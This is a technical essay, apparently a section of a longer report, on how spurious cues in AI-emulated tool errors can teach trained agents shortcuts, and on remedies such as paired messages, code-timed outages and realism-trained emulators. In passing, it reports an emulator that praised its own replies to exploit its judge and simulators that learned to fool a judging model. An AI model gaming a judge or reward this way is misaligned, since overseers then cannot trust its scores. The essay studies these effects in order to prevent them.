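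Using several emulators makes rewards noisier even when every emulator is accurate, because some write harder faults than others. GRPO, the training algorithm, compares the agent's attempts at the same task. Suppose the travel agent recovers from 80% of one emulator's faults and 40% of another's, and each emulator writes the faults for half of the attempts. Rewards would average 0.6 with a variance of 0.24, and 0.04 of that variance, or one sixth, would come from which emulator each attempt got.

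The trainer can avoid this by using one emulator for all attempts at a task and changing it from task to task. But within each task, the agent is still rewarded for following that emulator's cues, and it learns the opposite only from other tasks. Each training batch should therefore include tasks from every emulator, so that these conflicting effects can cancel before the agent's weights change.

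## Making the faults realistic or the cues uninformative

Mixing emulators weakens misleading cues, except those that all the emulators share. A trainer can also break the link between a cue and the kind of fault, or make the faults more like those of real tools. These remedies work with a single emulator, but each handles only some of the cues in wording, over-explanation and timing.

### The same message for different faults

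Balancing makes a cue equally common with every answer, so it no longer helps predict the answer. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, describe how this was done in VQA2.0, a dataset of questions about pictures. For each question and picture in an older dataset, its makers added a second picture for which the same question has a different answer. A model that ignores the pictures must give the same answer for both, so it can get at most one right.

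A trainer can pair faults in the same way. Suppose the travel agent's lookup fails with the message "The reservation system is temporarily unavailable". The trainer uses this message in two episodes that are identical up to that point. In one, the service recovers within seconds, and in the other it stays down. In the earlier example, 500 of the 1,000 messages contained "temporarily". If the trainer now uses each message once for a passing fault and once for a lasting one, the word appears in half of the faults of each kind.

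A rule based on the message's wording is then right only half the time, even in training, so the sound rule (wait, retry once, then switch) earns more reward however the emulator words its messages. Because the paired episodes share the whole message, the method also makes cues in the message uninformative, even ones nobody has noticed. It also limits over-explanation, since a message that has to fit both an outage and a forbidden fare change can't name the fare as the cause. The method doesn't remove timing cues after the fault, so if every temporary outage ended at the second call, the agent could still learn that.

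Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that balancing can work in general. If a dataset balances only single words, models can exploit pairs of words, and if it balances every combination, the text contains nothing to learn. Paired faults balance every combination, but an agent, unlike a text classifier, can call the tool again and learn from the result what it couldn't learn from the message.

Their other objection, which applies more directly, is that many correlations are sensible defaults that a reader needs when the context is incomplete, and balancing removes those as well. If an airline's system really writes "temporarily" in 95% of passing faults and 5% of lasting ones, an agent that has learned to ignore the word is right 90% of the time instead of 95%, and makes extra calls. The loss would be worse if the trainer paired an outage with a reservation code that doesn't exist, because "no reservation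 found" is a legitimate cue. Pairing therefore makes sense only for faults whose real messages are ambiguous. Where logs show how often real tools use a word for each kind of fault, the trainer can copy those rates instead of equalising them.

Balancing by deletion can also hurt performance. *When More is Less* (2023), a study of disease prediction with hospital data, examined 61 cases in which adding a second dataset had improved results. Balancing the combined data made results worse in 26 of them, probably because it meant throwing data away. Pairing adds episodes instead, so training takes more computing time.

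The trainer can also keep the emulator from knowing the fault kind. A program chooses the kind k, works out what a failing server could report, and passes only that content c to the emulator. The emulator's wording w can't then reveal anything more about k, so

P_train(k | c, w) = P_train(k | c)

This needs no paired messages, and it reduces over-explanation if c is as sparse as a real server's report. However, k must not appear anywhere else in the emulator's input, such as in an instruction about how the tool should behave later. Over-explanation is even easier to remove when the trainer asked for it, as Li and colleagues did in their prompts for Simia.

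An agent trained on balanced data may still represent the word internally. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) found that balancing doesn't remove a feature from a model's internal representation if the right answer depends on that feature in combination with others. Recovery depends on whether the word still changes the agent's actions, which crossed rewriting can test.

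### Fault times from code

A program can choose when calls fail, so that the spacing of failures doesn't reflect a language model's habits. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a simulator of 50,011 tools. Rules in code check each call and inject rate limits and network failures, while a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model writes replies only to valid calls. The injected failures therefore don't carry the model's style. If the code has one fixed string for each kind of failure, though, the string alone is enough to identify the kind.

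Timing is harder to balance than wording, because the timing of real faults is informative. If the program draws faults call by call, as in BENCH2ROBUST, the agent has no reason to learn to wait.

The program can instead draw the length of each outage in seconds and run a simulated clock that advances when the agent waits. For example, lengths could range from one second to 4,096 seconds (about 68 minutes), with each doubling equally likely. Half of the outages would then end within 64 seconds, but no particular retry would be certain to work. An agent could do well by waiting longer after each failure, as software often does. Lengths drawn from real outage records would be better than this invented range.

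### Rewriting by a second model

Another idea is to pass the emulator's messages through a second language model, which rewords them. In *A Ship of Theseus*, Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2023) studied how such rewording changes a text's apparent author. They trained classifiers on text from people and six language models, then had ChatGPT, PaLM 2 and two specialised programs paraphrase other texts from the same sources. On news articles, paraphrasing by ChatGPT replaced much of the original author's recognisable style with ChatGPT's. One classifier had an F1 score of 0.72 before any paraphrasing. After ChatGPT had reworded the articles once, the score was 0.26 for naming the original author and 0.65 when ChatGPT was counted as the author.

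Rewriting does not remove the original model's signature, though. Modarres and colleagues could still trace 72% of fully paraphrased replies to the model that first wrote them. An agent trained on rewritten messages can learn the traits that remain and those the second model adds.

For fault training, the question is what the rewritten message o′ reveals about the fault kind. If the second model sees only the original message o, then

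I(k; o′) ≤ I(k; o)

where I measures how much a message reduces uncertainty about k. Rewriting can't add information about the fault, but it can keep what was there. A faithful paraphrase turns "temporarily unavailable" into "should be back shortly", and the agent learns the new phrase instead. Over-explanation survives for the same reason, and timing doesn't change at all.

Selective rewriting can create a cue. If the trainer rewrites only the messages that contain "temporarily", most of which come from temporary faults, the second model's style becomes a sign that a fault is temporary. *RATE* (2024), a method for measuring what reward models respond to, deals with a similar problem. A model asked to change one attribute of a text often changes others by accident, so RATE rewrites each text a second time to change the attribute back. It then compares the two rewrites instead of comparing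 a rewrite with the original. A trainer should likewise run every fault message through the second model, or none.

### Training the emulator on real replies

A more ambitious remedy is to make the emulator's replies read like those of real tools. For *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected replies from more than 7,000 real web services and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. They tested the model on services not in its training data, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording matches the real reply.

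| Emulator | Successful calls | Failed calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 13.4 | 10.7 |
| MirrorAPI, trained on real replies | 35.6 | 89.9 |

The very large gap on failed calls suggests that real error messages follow conventions that GPT-4o doesn't reproduce without training. All the services came from one marketplace, so unseen services may have shared error formats with those in the training data.

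The failures also covered a narrow range, because Guo and colleagues kept about 10,000 failed calls caused by missing or wrong parameters but filtered out temporary outages as noise. Their model's input is also limited to the tool's documentation and the current call, so it cannot keep a service down across calls. The model could remove much of the artificial wording and over-explanation from messages about bad calls, but the travel agent would still need another source of outages.

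Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, used a different training signal, for simulated users rather than tools. Matching one recorded reply is a poor target, they argue, because the same person could have said many other things. They instead showed a judging model the user's history and two replies, one from the real user and one from the simulator. The judge gave a score s from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human one) to 7 (the simulated reply is), and the simulator's reward was

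r = (min{s, 5} − 1) / 6

A score of 4, which means the judge can't decide, earns 0.5, and any score of 5 or more earns 0.67. Wang and colleagues capped the reward there because early versions of the simulator learned to seem more human to the judge than real people did.

They then asked 360 people to pick the real user's reply from such pairs, and collected 600 judgements for each simulator in each setting. People would pick a perfect imitation half the time.

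| Training of the 8-billion-parameter simulator | Picked as human, chat (%) | Picked as human, Reddit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of real replies only | 49 | 41 |
| Plus a reward for similar content | 50 | 52 |
| Plus the Turing reward | 57 | 50 |

People couldn't reliably spot the simulator trained with the Turing reward. In chat, they picked it as the human over the real user 57% of the time, with a margin of error of 5 points, so it may seem more human than real users despite the cap.

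Wang and colleagues name the judge's blind spots as a weakness, since a simulator may learn to exploit them instead of becoming more human. The Qwen-AgentWorld emulator that praised its own replies exploited its judge in this way. For fault emulators, one blind spot comes from the method itself, because the judge sees one message at a time. Suppose real servers write "temporarily" in half of their messages, whether or not the fault will pass. An emulator that also uses the word in half of its messages, but only for passing faults, would look perfectly realistic to this judge, yet the agent would have a perfect cue. To catch this, the judge would have to see each message together with what happened next, so the trainer would need real logs that show whether the service recovered.

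### One faithful simulator or many

Realism matters here only if it makes better agents. *MIMESIS* tests whether realistic simulated users do this. It trains a 9-billion-parameter simulator on 21.2 million examples of real conversation, and then on 2,155 conversations whose users had also reported what they were thinking. It then uses reinforcement learning to teach the simulator 13 awkward behaviours, such as adding requirements late or not answering a question.

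The researchers used the same algorithm to train one agent with MIMESIS as the user and another with GPT-5.5. The agent trained with MIMESIS did better with all nine unfamiliar simulators. It averaged 29.5 across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for the other agent. Its advantage ranged from 1.5 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

One good simulator can therefore prepare an agent for many unfamiliar ones, which is the purpose of using a mix. But no agent was trained with a mix, so the experiment doesn't show that one faithful simulator is better than several ordinary ones. MIMESIS's 13 behaviours also make it act like different customers, which gives it some of the variety of a mix. The gain could come from that variety or from harder conversations, as well as from realism.

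The result also does not show that the agent trained with GPT-5.5 had learned a shortcut. Showing that would require comparing its score with GPT-5.5 as the user to its scores with unfamiliar simulators, but the published comparison covers only the nine other simulators. The closest substitute is GPT-5.6. The agent scored 26.9 with it, barely above its average, so it gained little from a simulator related to the one used in training.

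A simulator built for the purpose isn't necessarily faithful. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks, then scored 31 simulators from 0 to 100 by how closely they resembled those people. Real people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best general-purpose model scored 76.0, while four specialised simulators scored between 46.9 and 67.2. A trainer who plans to rely on one emulator should therefore measure its realism first.

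### Noise in the text the agent reads

The easiest remedy is to add irrelevant text to what the agent reads, in the hope that it learns to pick out what matters. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, tried this in environments without injected faults. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning in one environment and tested it in others. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld, which also appeared in the PIPE tests, and a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban.

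In half of the training attempts, they added details irrelevant to the goal. In one of ALFWorld's household tasks, the text might mention that the wall was blue, or that a monitor was showing a shopping page. They started from two models, one of which had already been trained to imitate recorded runs, and repeated each experiment three times. The scores below are simple averages of the published success rates in the environments not used for training.

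| Starting model | Trained in | Before training (%) | Trained without noise (%) | Trained with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without imitation | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| | WebShop | 19.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 |
| | Sokoban | 30.1 | 17.8 | 23.0 |
| With imitation | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| | WebShop | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| | Sokoban | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |

Noise helped in unfamiliar environments in all six comparisons, by 1.2 to 5.3 points, but made little difference in the training environment. (The paper gives relative gains of 33% to 43% for the model without imitation, but its success rates imply 20% to 30%.) Even with noise, the agent always did worse in unfamiliar environments after training than before, so noise only reduced the damage from training.

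Adding irrelevant remarks, such as ones about blue walls, would probably do little against a shortcut in fault messages, because the word "temporarily" would remain just as good a predictor. The remarks might disrupt rules that depend on a message's exact length or layout, but not rules that depend on the advice in an over-tidy message or on the timing of faults.

Adding noise to the messages would make "temporarily" a weaker cue only if the noise contained that word. For example, a program could insert a remark that the service is temporarily keeping extra logs. If it does this in a share n of the messages that lack the word, the difference between the word's frequency in passing and in lasting faults falls from 0.90 to 0.90(1 − n). When n is just over 11%, the difference is below 0.80 and the sound rule works better. This method has two problems that pairing the messages avoids. A capable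 agent might learn to tell the inserted remarks from the emulator's own use of the word, and the trainer has to know which word to insert.

### Cost, real data and evidence

The remedies differ most in what they require from real systems.

| Remedy | Main cost | Needed from real systems | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message for several faults | More episodes; some useful wording lost | Knowledge of which faults look alike | Balanced datasets for classifiers |
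| Fault times from code | Very little | Outage lengths, if timing is to be realistic | Language models' failures at random sampling |
| Rewriting by a second model | One more model call per message | Nothing | Studies of authorship, mostly discouraging |
| Emulator trained for realism | Collecting data, training, often a judge | Many recorded failures, outages included | Similarity to real replies; agents trained with simulated users |
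| Irrelevant text | Very little | Nothing | Six comparisons without injected faults |
| Several emulators | Running every model | Nothing | Simulated users and robot simulators |

No study has measured whether any of these remedies removes a shortcut from an agent trained on emulated faults. Arithmetic partly justifies balancing and code-drawn timing even without such a study. If two faults have the same message, an agent can't use its wording to tell them apart, whichever model wrote it. Emulator diversity has no such guarantee, because it works only if the models happen to differ in the right way.

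Making the faults realistic has worked best with trained agents, but it takes a lot of computation. The first stage of training MIMESIS took almost five days on 32 graphics processors. An airline that trains an agent for its own booking system may have years of logged outages to learn from. A developer of general-purpose agents can't collect failures from tools its customers haven't chosen yet, so it has more reason to make the cues uninformative.

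Some developers avoid emulating the tools. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* lists three systems, AutoForge, EnvScaler and AWM, that automatically build training environments as executable code with local databases. Replies come from running software, so a rebooking, for example, changes the stored reservation. But if a language model wrote the code, it also wrote the error messages, and the agent will read the same few strings in every episode.
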